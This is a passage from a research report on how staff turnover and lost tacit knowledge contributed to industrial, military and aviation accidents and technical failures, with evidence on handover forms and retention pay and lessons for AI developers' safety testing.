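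Operators lost easy access to engineering knowledge, and the engineers came to understand the plant less well. The Lloyd's Market Association (2025), an insurance body, lists both effects among the significant contributors to the accident, based on the formal investigation and other analyses. Esso had also never carried out a hazard and operability study of the part of the plant that failed. In such a study, a team works through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if a flow stopped or a temperature fell too far. The study would have required both people who knew the plant and people who knew the engineering.

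*The Esso Longford gas plant accident* (Dawson, 1999), the report of Victoria's Royal Commission, was cautious about the engineers' move. It said that if Esso had moved the engineers and skipped the study to control costs, its management practices "may have been a contributing factor" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 1999). The commissioners did not think the evidence allowed them to go further. The World Socialist Web Site, a partisan outlet, objected that this played down the job cuts. Between 1992 and 1998 Esso had cut 224 jobs, 16% of its workforce, and halved its maintenance staff. The move and the cuts happened over the same years, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

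The Commission was much firmer about training, and found that the ultimate cause was Esso's failure to give employees the knowledge they needed to deal with what happened. Operators who had never learned that cold steel can shatter might not have asked an engineer for help even if one had been nearby, though an engineer on site might have noticed the trouble without being asked.

Esso had a procedure for assessing changes but did not apply it to organisational changes, so nobody formally considered what the plant would lose when the engineers moved. The Commission recommended that Victoria require operators of major hazard sites to submit a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the site is safe enough to run.

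### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid spilled from a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, investigated the accident. At the board's urging, BP also set up a panel under former Secretary of State James Baker to review safety at all five of its American refineries.

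The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) cites the Baker panel's count of nine plant managers at the BP refinery since 1997, including five from 2001 to 2003. BP also repeatedly changed the job. In 2001 it combined the refinery with four chemical plants under a single director and put an operations manager in charge of the refinery. It replaced the director in 2002, lost the operations manager later that year, and then split up the combined site. From 2001 to 2004, the refinery's process safety specialists, who work to prevent fires and explosions, belonged to a shared department and did not report directly to the refinery's leader.

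The people closest to the danger knew about it, so lost knowledge was not the main problem. The refinery lacked a leader with the time, money and motivation to remove the danger. Eight earlier incidents had involved the same vent system. In more than three quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the level gauge's range. The refinery's business plan, dated eight days before the explosion, included a warning that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

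Weeks before the explosion, the refinery's managers asked consultants from a firm called Telos what made safety so difficult there. The consultants replied that they had never seen so many changes of leadership in so short a time, and that safety initiatives lasted no longer than the leaders who started them. Injuries to workers counted against the current manager, but neglected equipment might not fail until later, "on someone else's watch", so managers found it more acceptable to save money on maintenance. Even complete handover records would not solve this problem.

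Neither body concluded that the succession of managers caused the explosion. One of the four organisational causes the Board listed was that BP had not effectively evaluated the safety effects of major changes in organisation, personnel and policy. BP's policy required it to manage such changes, but staff mostly just discussed them. Baker, Bowman and colleagues (2007), in *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel*, found that process safety leadership "appeared to have suffered" from the high turnover of plant managers. Under their terms of reference, they were not to duplicate the Board's search for the root causes of the explosion, and their finding covers BP's refineries in general.

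There is also good evidence that keeping one manager would not have been enough. The Board traced attempts to get rid of such vent systems back to 1991, six years before the count of nine managers begins. In late 2004, after three deaths at the refinery that year, BP's executives asked for a 25% budget cut. The refinery's leader argued that the cut was too deep and won back less than half of it. A manager with ten years in the post might have argued more effectively, but people higher up would still have made the decision. The Board made a stronger case against the budget cuts than against the turnover, because it linked the cuts directly to poor maintenance, training and staffing.

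After the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) recommended that American regulators require companies to assess the safety effects of organisational changes, including personnel changes and budget cuts. AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025) reports that the board has since closed 25 of the 26 recommendations it made after the explosion.

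### Nimrod XV230, 2006

XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft more than 30 years old, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel could leak onto very hot pipes in the bottom of the fuselage. The Ministry of Defence had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet that should have identified this danger. Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

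The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), includes a chapter called *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, which lists 20 programmes of reorganisation and savings that followed a 1998 defence review. The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and the inspectorate that checked flight safety. It also removed a tier of senior officers from the chain of responsibility for airworthiness. George Baber, the head of the Nimrod project team, told the inquiry that he felt "abandoned" when the tier above him was removed.

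Baber's team, which was responsible for the safety case, gave management of the task to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision, according to the executive summary reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The report also severely criticised BAE Systems, the contractor that did much of the work. The team lacked support, and the officers who might have noticed that the person was too junior for such an important safety check were no longer in the chain of command.

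Haddon-Cave called the organisational pressures "a significant causal factor" in the loss of the aircraft. His is the strongest claim about organisational change in the five inquiries, but turnover was not his main subject. He blamed the ministry's drive for savings, which included a target of cutting the logistics organisation's costs by 20% in about five years. The drive led to reorganisation, and both distracted managers from the aircraft. He thought this partly explained the personal failures of Baber and a colleague but did not excuse them.

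His criticism of short postings comes from a different chapter, quoted on BAFF's *Nimrod Review* page. There he listed weaknesses in the ministry's personnel system, including two-year postings, "gapping" (leaving a post empty), "double-hatting" (giving one person two posts), fading skills and a lack of trained safety engineers. He recommended a new personnel strategy to deal with each of them. He was describing weaknesses that still existed in 2009, and the list does not attribute any mistake on XV230 to a two-year posting, so it does not prove that short postings cause fatal accidents.

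A review team warned in 1998 that the Nimrod force had too few people and declining experience. Officials dismissed this as emotive "crew-room level" comment. Hindsight cannot have shaped the warning, because it predates both the crash and most of the cuts. It also shows that experience was already falling before the period Haddon-Cave criticised most.

Sources disagree about how far back the trouble went. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* traces the failures to a policy of 1987. That page has little authority, but in a 2013 speech, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave himself described fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that alarmed nobody. The cuts after 1998 therefore cannot explain how the hazard arose, though they may explain why the safety case missed it.

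### Alaska Airlines flight 1282, 2024

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737-9 minutes after the plane left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. Nobody died, but seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that others could repair rivets beside it, and had closed it without the bolts.

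According to the Board's final report of 2025, the factory's door team had 24 members. None had been trained to open a door plug, and only one had done it before. That person was on holiday when the team opened this one.

Boeing's procedures required a removal record whenever workers opened or removed a part such as the plug. The record would have shown that the bolts needed refitting and required an inspector to check the result. Nobody created one, so nobody inspected the plug, and cabin wall panels soon hid it. The aircraft flew for about two months before the plug came out.

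The Board gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow the removal procedure correctly every time, rather than the experienced worker's holiday. Boeing had a history of problems with that procedure, so the experienced worker might have skipped the record too. The Board also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates Boeing, for ineffective oversight. It recommended that Boeing set up structured on-the-job training that defines the tasks a worker must master and tracks whether each trainee can do them alone. It also wanted a design change to help ensure workers close the plug completely.

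Strictly speaking, this accident involved no turnover, because the missing worker was coming back. Turnover may still explain the team's inexperience, since Boeing lost many long-serving staff during the pandemic and then hired people who were new to aircraft. But when only one of a team's 24 members has done a task, a holiday or an illness can leave the team without that experience, just as a resignation can. An AI developer can find out which of its safety tests depend on one person before anybody leaves.

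### Specialists, leaders and money

Keeping the same people in place would have helped in some of these cases much more than in others.

| Accident | What had changed | Would keeping the same people in place have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flixborough | A specialist had left | Probably |
| Longford | Specialists had moved away | Possibly, but operators also needed training |
| Texas City | Leaders kept changing | Doubtful while the budget cuts continued |
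| Nimrod XV230 | Senior posts had gone and the organisation kept changing | Doubtful under the same savings targets |
| Flight 1282 | A specialist was on holiday | Nobody relevant is known to have left; more trained staff might have |

Losing a specialist mattered most when a particular technical decision came up while the person was away. At both Flixborough and the Boeing factory, the decision took a day or two, and the people who carried it out did not realise it was difficult. Nypro had told its engineers they could call Hughes, but this was not enough because they saw no problem to call him about. A safer rule would have listed the decisions that nobody could make without him.

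Changes of leadership harmed safety more slowly. They affected what managers paid attention to and how long safety programmes lasted, though no single decision depended on them. Their effects are hard to separate from those of cost pressure, because the executives who replaced managers and reorganised departments often also cut budgets. Investigators had clear evidence that cuts weakened safety at Texas City and in the Ministry of Defence, but thinner evidence that leadership turnover did further harm.

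Nypro's stand-in lacked the training for the post, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while it had an interim head of safety, which suggests that a temporary leader can be effective. The person filling in needs to be competent and have enough authority to stop the work.

### Why accident inquiries mislead about causes

Accident inquiries start with a disaster, so they don't examine plants where an important post was vacant and no accident followed. If 200 of 1,000 chemical plants have an important engineering vacancy, and ten of the 1,000 have a serious accident, about two of those accidents will happen at plants with a vacancy even if vacancies make no difference. Investigators will find the vacancy at those plants and may well write a convincing account of how it contributed. If vacancies double the risk, the share of accidents at such plants rises from a fifth to about a third. Telling these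 two possibilities apart reliably would take around 80 accidents chosen without regard to staffing, so five accidents chosen because investigators found someone missing cannot show which is true.

BP's failure to assess its reorganisations may well have been dangerous, but it was too common in the industry to explain why the explosion happened at Texas City. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cited a 2002 survey in which only 44% of American chemical companies covered organisational change in their procedures for managing change. More than half therefore had the same gap as BP, and very few of them had a comparable explosion.

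Telos's consultants acknowledged that rapid turnover of senior leaders might be normal elsewhere in BP, but they thought its effect was particularly strong at Texas City. Baker and colleagues came closest to a comparison, because they visited all five of BP's American refineries. They found significant weaknesses in process safety culture at every one, although Cherry Point, in Washington state, had a very open and trusting atmosphere. Five refineries under one owner are too few to show how much of the difference came from their managers' length of service.

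Large inquiries also search so thoroughly that they would find resignations, reorganisations and worried emails at almost any big organisation. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board interviewed 370 witnesses about Texas City and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Before the accident, the worried emails would have been mixed in with warnings about things that never went wrong.

Hindsight affects witnesses as well. Hughes told the Flixborough inquiry that he would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors if anyone had asked him. He was probably sincere, but he said this after 28 people had died, when almost any engineer would have said the same. The court also compared what happened with what an ideal works engineer, with enough status to get his way, would probably have done. It did not claim that the engineer who had left would have done this, and engineers sometimes give in to a manager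 who wants the plant running again.

An inquiry's findings about staffing can also depend on a disputed physical cause. Highly qualified experts told the Flixborough court that a smaller pipe nearby had burst first, and that the resulting fire and explosion broke the temporary pipe. If they were right, the vacant post would matter much less. The court rejected their theory because it required a long series of unlikely events. The court had heard 173 witnesses over 70 days, so its judgement deserves respect, but the link between the vacancy and the explosion can be no more certain than that judgement.

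Sponsors set limits on some inquiries. Haddon-Cave had no statutory powers and worked in Ministry of Defence premises with staff on loan from the ministry. These arrangements probably did not soften his conclusions, since he severely criticised named senior officers. The government asked the Flixborough court to identify immediate lessons as quickly as possible, so the court did not study how other plants dealt with similar vacancies.

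### What a good inquiry can establish

Unlike the hospital statistics, inquiries can still show how a person's absence leads to a missed check. Investigators need to identify a check that somebody would normally have made, then show that nobody made it because a particular person was absent and that it would have revealed the fault. The five cases meet this standard to different degrees.

Of these accidents, Flixborough comes closest to showing that the loss of staff contributed. The investigators knew which post was vacant on the day of the decision, and the manufacturer's guide shows that a competent check would have found the fault at the time. It is uncertain whether a works engineer would have made that check. For flight 1282, the missing record clearly led to the missing inspection, but it is unclear whether the worker's absence led to the missing record. At Longford, the investigators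 could identify the engineers who had moved and the hazard study that Esso never did, but they could not show that the move was why Esso never did the study. At Texas City, no particular missed check can be traced to the turnover of managers.

Even one well-traced case proves that a type of failure can happen, which is enough to justify a simple precaution such as deciding in advance who must approve a modification when the works engineer's post is vacant. A single case is weaker support for an expensive measure, such as a large retention bonus, because it does not show how often the failure happens.

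An AI developer could avoid much of the selection problem by investigating launches that went well. It could choose some at random each year, list the safety checks each one required, and find out who normally did them, who did them that time, and whether anyone skipped one because a colleague was away. If people skipped checks just as often when the usual staff were present, the developer would know that absences were not its main problem.

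## Case studies of skills that documents failed to preserve

The engineers at Flixborough never consulted the guide that would have warned them about their temporary pipe. In other cases, specialists read everything published about a technique and still could not make it work. Sociologists and government auditors have studied a few of these failures closely enough to find out what the documents lacked.

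### The TEA laser

Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. It ran at a higher gas pressure than earlier lasers, which could make it more powerful. At such pressures, an electric current tends to jump through the gas as an arc instead of spreading evenly, as the laser requires. The Canadians prevented arcs by sending very short pulses of current across the laser instead of along it. The equipment cost no more than about £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

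In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the technique for building TEA lasers reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped to pass the technique on. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. About thirteen new papers a quarter were citing the original article at the time. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser.

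Every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser itself. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed. A manager who has read every report on a safety test but never run it may be equally poor at passing a departing specialist's skill on to a successor.

Even the successful builders did not know which details mattered. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice could not. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

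Secrecy explains part of the failure. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it", but never enough to let anyone else do it. Competing laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The early papers were therefore a poor test of how much a helpful author could have written down. A later article included scale drawings, photographs and part numbers, and an American laboratory set out to follow it. The laboratory's staff first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from a different material. Collins published before anyone knew whether the American laboratory's laser would work.

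### Measuring sapphire

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a measurement that Western physicists failed to repeat for about 20 years. The quality factor, or Q, of a solid measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists wanted mirrors with a very high Q for detecting gravitational waves. A team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, but nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million.

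A vibration of frequency f falls to 37% of its starting size in Q/(πf) seconds. The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so this takes 53 minutes if Q is 400 million and less than 7 minutes if it is 50 million. The experimenter hangs the crystal from a loop of thread in a vacuum. Energy also escapes through the thread, its clamp and the remaining air, and the losses add up:

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(apparatus)

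If the Western crystals were as good as the best Russian ones, a reading of 50 million meant that seven eighths of the lost energy was escaping through the apparatus. Clumsy work therefore makes the reading too low and hardly ever too high.

In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Chekhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow group then tried 20 ways of hanging a crystal Chekhov had left them, but got no higher than about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and found this crystal was worse than he had said. They still trusted him, because they had watched him work. He came back in 1999 with another crystal, and after another week together they measured more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian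 present.

Some of what Chekhov taught the Glasgow group was simple. He hung the crystal on fine silk thread instead of the steel piano wire they had used, and he kept the thread short. For trial runs he accepted a poorer vacuum, which halved the two and a half hours they had spent pumping out the air. Other parts were harder to put into words. A Russian book had mentioned that the thread needed a film of fat, such as pork fat, but there was no good way to describe the right amount. Chekhov sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear, and the group found that only some people's skin grease worked.

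The group thought they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a reading after getting it several times in a morning, while Chekhov kept making tiny adjustments for days. Collins treats this as knowledge of how hard the measurement is, which an author can easily write down. He suggests that scientists report how many months and attempts their first success took, and how many runs they typically need now.

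Capability tests of AI models can also give scores that are too low, because an unskilled tester may fail to draw out what the model can do. The Glasgow group kept trying because they believed the Moscow figure. A new tester who gets a low score on a new model has no such figure to aim for, and the company would like the score to be low. A note that the previous tester needed 40 attempts to get a good result would at least discourage the successor from stopping after two.

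Visits may not have been essential. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had repeated the Russian result independently, using tungsten wire. Collins himself blamed missing tacit knowledge for only part of the 20-year delay.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for the US Navy's submarine missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s, and the government later stopped production and dismantled the facility. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed to make Fogbank again. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NNSA had kept few records of the process, that almost everyone who knew how to carry it out had retired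 or left, and that only a small pilot plant remained.

NNSA recognised at the outset that Fogbank was one of the programme's biggest risks. It planned to build a new facility early, use the pilot plant for practice in the meantime and develop an alternative material. The plan was sensible, but NNSA did not carry out any part of it fully:

- The new facility opened about a year late, which left one year instead of two for relearning the process. The construction schedule had no slack, and NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied.
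- Work at the pilot plant stopped after 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other weapons. It resumed in 2004 and showed that certain techniques strongly affected quality, but the staff did less of it than planned.
- NNSA gave up on the alternative in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. It did not return to the idea until March 2007.

That month NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", but still finished the first refurbished warhead a year after its September 2007 target. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, made up of $22 million to fix production, $23 million for the alternative material and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby. The widely repeated total of $92 million includes the $23 million for the alternative twice.

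Los Alamos National Laboratory explained the cause in *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. The original purification process had left behind an impurity that slightly changed the material's structure, and a later production step depended on that change. The original staff had never documented, tested or controlled it. The modern process removed more of the impurity, which made the final product worse. Once the new team understood this, it worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, added that amount and monitored it.

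Even if the original workers had written down everything they knew, their notes would not have explained the impurity. A complete record of what they did might have been more useful, provided that the new team followed the old purification method exactly. The former staff could also have helped by insisting on the old method, even without knowing why it worked. An AI developer has an advantage because it can keep the original test code, the model version and the full transcripts. A successor who gets a strange score can then rerun the old test and look for what has changed.

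NNSA denied having lost the recipe. Its statement, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), attributed the trouble to restarting a complex process from scratch, but conceded that the retirement of experienced staff had made the job harder. The Center thought that poor planning and management had mattered at least as much as the lack of trained workers. GAO's dates support this, since the new facility's delay matched the programme's delay almost exactly.

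NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* goes further and argues that restarting production needed only "some emphasis". Code Blue is evidence against this, because the restart missed its September 2007 deadline despite months of top priority.

Several of these commentators had something to gain. NNSA was defending its competence, and critics of a proposed new warhead did not want Fogbank used as an argument for building it. Lewis (2008), who writes about arms control, remarked that officials had been happier to talk about Fogbank when it might bring in money for that warhead. GAO's account is the most convincing because it covers both causes. NNSA needed time to relearn the process because it had lost skilled staff and records, and it then wasted half of that time through bad management.

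Better records can preserve a good deal. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026), the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado, which made thousands of plutonium cores for warheads, documented every process in detail. The plant has closed, but Los Alamos staff still use its records and can now search more than two million documents with an AI tool. Los Alamos does not claim that anyone could make the cores from the files alone, and it also relies on mentoring for lessons that no manual contains.

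### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used interviews with designers and the history of how nuclear weapons spread to argue in 1995 that a country could partly lose the ability to design them. Designers used computer programs that simplified the physics, so they had to judge when to trust the results and whether a change to a proven design was safe to make. They learned this judgement from senior colleagues and from test explosions, which showed them where their predictions had been wrong. The United States had stopped testing in 1992. If design work also stopped, and the experienced designers retired without training anyone, their judgement would be lost. Later designers would have the documents but would have to reinvent part of the skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi called this "uninvention" in a qualified sense.

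Early nuclear weapons programs offer suggestive but ambiguous evidence that documents fail to preserve some skills. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 but did not test its own until 1949. Britain had sent scientists to work at Los Alamos during the war and still needed until 1952. Both countries also had to build reactors and chemical plants to produce the plutonium, so missing skill alone does not explain the delays. The Fogbank delay is ambiguous for the same reason.

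Another objection is that people usually rebuild what they have lost. NNSA describes the new Fogbank as "as good as, if not better than, the original product". This makes the loss look less serious, though it is consistent with MacKenzie and Spinardi, who expected reinvention to be possible. Knowing that something once worked also helps a great deal. A physicist told Collins that helium-neon lasers take so much patience to start that nobody would believe in them without knowing they could work.

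More than 30 years without nuclear tests have not settled whether weapons skills can be lost. In 2009 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wrote that Americans knew more about their warheads, and had more confidence in them, than when they were testing. But the United States never let its expert groups disappear. *The Artisanal Nuke*, a thesis on the Air University website, describes the upkeep of the warheads as an "artisanal preservation effort" by teams working at a detailed level. MacKenzie and Spinardi predicted that skills would be lost if nobody trained successors, and the government has kept paying people to do this work.

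### What the cases leave out

These cases can't be used to estimate how often documents fail. Collins said his laser builders were probably an unusually good illustration of his argument, because their field was new and experimental. GAO chose Fogbank because it was one of the refurbishment's most significant technical problems, so the case has the same bias towards failure as the accident inquiries.

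The cases also have no comparison group. There was no second Fogbank programme that kept its staff, so nobody can tell how much of the $69 million a retention scheme would have saved.

The case studies are also biased in the other direction, because researchers can study only the losses that somebody notices. Failure was easy to notice with a TEA laser, which either produces a beam or does not, and with Fogbank, which NNSA could test against a specification. In less settled fields, scientists may be unable to tell whether an experiment was done properly without knowing what result it should have given, which is what they are trying to find out. Collins calls this the experimenter's regress, and many tests of AI models have the same problem. A team could lose the skill to run such a test but keep producing plausible scores, so the loss might never appear in a case study.

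### Write it down, practise it or keep the group together

In the sapphire paper, Collins listed five kinds of knowledge that a visit can pass on. In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he later sorted tacit knowledge into three broader kinds, each of which needs a different remedy. *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins* (Pinch, 2013) calls the book arguably Collins's most complete statement on the subject.

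Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but have not. They may be hiding it, may not realise that others lack it, or may not know that it matters. The banister rail, the short thread and the Fogbank impurity are all examples. The remedy is to write it down, but experts are bad at guessing what a newcomer doesn't know. A successor can help by trying to run a test from the written instructions while the expert is still employed, because every question the successor has to ask reveals a gap.

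Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body and brain. Polanyi's cyclist uses it to stay upright, and one of the Glasgow physicists used it when he looked at a band of grease and could "sort of tell" that there was too little. Someone who has read thousands of model transcripts may recognise an evasive answer in a similar way. Written advice has limited use in teaching this kind of skill. Newcomers need practice, preferably on old cases with known answers and beside someone who can correct them.

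Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Cycling in traffic takes this knowledge as well as balance, because a cyclist has to understand what local drivers expect, which differs between cities. Taber's summary of the book describes individuals as "parasites" that feed on knowledge located in society. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (2021), Collins describes science as more like "learning a language or culture" than passing on pieces of information. In a safety team, collective tacit knowledge might be a shared sense of how strange a result has to be before someone should delay a launch.

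One resignation does little damage to collective knowledge, because the rest of the group still has it and can teach a newcomer. The knowledge disappears when the group breaks up, even if every member stays at the company, so a bonus that keeps one expert would not preserve it. The group has to keep doing real work together, with new members joining before the old ones leave, and this costs money even when the group has little to do. Part of the $24 million that NNSA spent on standby in 2008 went to maintaining the skills of technicians who were waiting for refurbished warheads to assemble.

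## Trials of handover and retention measures

Researchers need a comparison group to measure how much a better file or a retained expert helps, and the case studies had none. Most researchers who have made such comparisons worked in health care, where thousands of staff do similar jobs. They have focused mainly on a form that doctors use to hand over patients at the end of a shift.

### The I-PASS handover form

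I-PASS is a set of five headings that a doctor going off shift covers for each patient. The table applies them to an invented case, a girl in hospital with asthma. Without the headings, the doctor might say only that she is improving and needs nothing overnight.

| Heading | What the doctors say with the form |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | She could get worse tonight. |
| Patient summary | She is six, came in this morning with an asthma attack, and is improving slowly on inhaled treatment every two hours. |
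| Action list | Check her breathing at 10 p.m. and 2 a.m. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | On her last stay she got worse suddenly at night. If she needs treatment more often than every two hours, call intensive care. |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the plan and asks who is on call in intensive care. |

When doctors hand over patients without a form, they often mention the patient's history and outstanding tasks, but they are much less likely to give a contingency plan or repeat back what they have heard. If a patient starts struggling to breathe at night, a doctor who received only a short handover has to work out how serious the problem is and whom to call.

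*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) tested the I-PASS handover program on children's wards at nine American and Canadian hospitals. Junior doctors had a two-hour workshop, an hour of role play and a computer module. Senior doctors learned to observe handovers and give feedback, and each hospital ran a poster campaign. A research nurse at each hospital searched patients' records for mistakes five days a week, for six months before the training period and six months after it.

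The study covered 10,740 admissions. Errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

Every hospital received the training, so the researchers could only compare each one with its own past. If children's hospitals were getting safer anyway, this comparison would overstate the effect of I-PASS. The nurses also knew whether the training had taken place, although the two doctors who classified each incident did not. Reassuringly, the rate of unpreventable harm hardly changed (from 3.0 to 2.8 per 100 admissions). It should have fallen too if the nurses had simply become less thorough.

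Other details are less reassuring. Errors in taking histories and examining patients fell from 43 to zero. Better handovers can't easily explain such a complete fall, and the staff may have started classifying these errors differently. Medication errors, about half of the total, did not fall significantly. The total fell by 368 errors, 155 of them at one hospital. Without that hospital, the overall fall would have been about 17% instead of 23%. Errors did not fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals, although handovers improved there too.

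The study also does not show how much the form and the training each contributed to the results, because it tested them together. An employer that copied the five headings but skipped the role play and the observers would be using a method that Starmer and colleagues did not test.

### Later tests of I-PASS

*Mentored Implementation of I-PASS for Better Handoffs and Safer Care* (Landrigan, 2024) describes a larger project in 32 hospitals, many of them treating adults. Doctors experienced in I-PASS coached each hospital for 18 months. The share of spoken handovers that usually or always covered all five headings rose from 21% to 64%, and harm from bad handovers fell by about 47% (the report's own summary gives 42%). However, the figures for harm came from junior doctors, who estimated each month how many patients a poor handover had hurt. Only 58.6% of them responded, and they knew that their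 hospital was trying to improve. The project also had no comparison hospitals.

Shekelle, Motala and Lawson (2025) looked for stronger evidence on I-PASS in their review for *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, published by the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. They found ten studies, only two of which were randomised trials. In both trials, intensive care units switched to I-PASS one after another in random order. Neither trial found a significant benefit for patients.

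In the Argentine trial, six children's units had 60.4 preventable injuries per 1,000 days of care both with and without I-PASS. The confidence interval runs from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase, so a 30% reduction like the one in the 2014 study is unlikely there. In the American trial, doctors were less likely to say a poor handover had left them unprepared (7.2% of handovers, down from 10.2%), but patients did not leave intensive care any sooner.

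Supporters of I-PASS can reasonably reply that intensive care staff already check patients constantly, so they may catch what was left out of a bad handover. Units that were waiting for their turn may also have improved early because they knew about the study. Length of stay depends on so many other things that a better handover might not change it, but this point does not apply to the Argentine trial, which counted preventable injuries directly.

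AHRQ rated the evidence that I-PASS reduces harm as moderate. The study designs alone supported only a low rating, but the reviewers raised it partly because I-PASS makes sense in theory and similar methods have worked in aviation. They acknowledged that almost all the evidence of benefit to patients came from I-PASS's developers. *Effect of a Multispecialty Faculty Handoff Initiative on Safety Culture* discloses that one of these developers, Amy Starmer, holds shares in a company that sells handover training. The company dates from 2016, so it cannot have influenced the 2014 study, but her shareholding is another reason to want independent trials.

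Other recent work mostly shows that people can learn to use the form:

- Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that written handovers were still better after 18 months, but readmissions did not change significantly.
- At a hospital in Sudan, the share of handovers that stated how ill the patient was rose from 22% to more than two thirds, according to *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine*. A 2026 audit at another Sudanese hospital, *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, found that doctors used all five headings more.

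The two largest studies both trained junior doctors, and *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* raises the question of whether more experienced doctors would keep using the form. Safety specialists at AI developers are more like experienced doctors than trainees, so a developer that introduced a handover form would have to check whether senior staff were using it.

*Physician inpatient handoffs* (2025), a systematic review of efforts to improve handovers between hospital doctors, also found mixed results and few randomised trials. Another trial, covered by AHRQ, had an unusually good control. Doctors in seven German intensive care wards used a handover checklist on a tablet in some periods and an irrelevant checklist, with items such as vaccination status, in others. Any benefit from carrying a tablet or taking part in a study should have appeared in both. Deaths, length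 of stay and readmissions did not differ significantly, though patients' organs functioned better in the first 24 hours when doctors used the handover checklist.

Together, these studies make it very likely that a handover form, combined with training, improves what people tell each other. The combination probably also prevents some harm on ordinary wards, but the true reduction may well be smaller than 30%.

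### Pay and workload in nursing homes

A good handover limits the damage when someone leaves, but employers can also try to keep people, most obviously by paying them more. *Heterogeneous effects of nursing staff wages on turnover* (Pradhan, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much this helps in 12,874 American nursing homes. It compared pay, including benefits, in 2021–2023 with turnover a year later. The study is observational, because nobody assigned wages at random.

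| Staff | Average hourly pay and benefits | Average yearly turnover | Change in turnover for each extra $1 an hour, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | $48.88 | 56.5% | +0.01 (−0.15 to +0.17) |
| Licensed practical nurses | $38.27 | 58.4% | −0.11 (−0.35 to +0.12) |
| Nursing assistants | $23.44 | 62.8% | −0.35 (−0.59 to −0.11) |

Only nursing assistants, the lowest paid, showed a significant but small response. Giving 100 full-time assistants an extra dollar an hour would cost about $208,000 a year and prevent about a third of one departure. At that rate, preventing one departure would cost almost $600,000.

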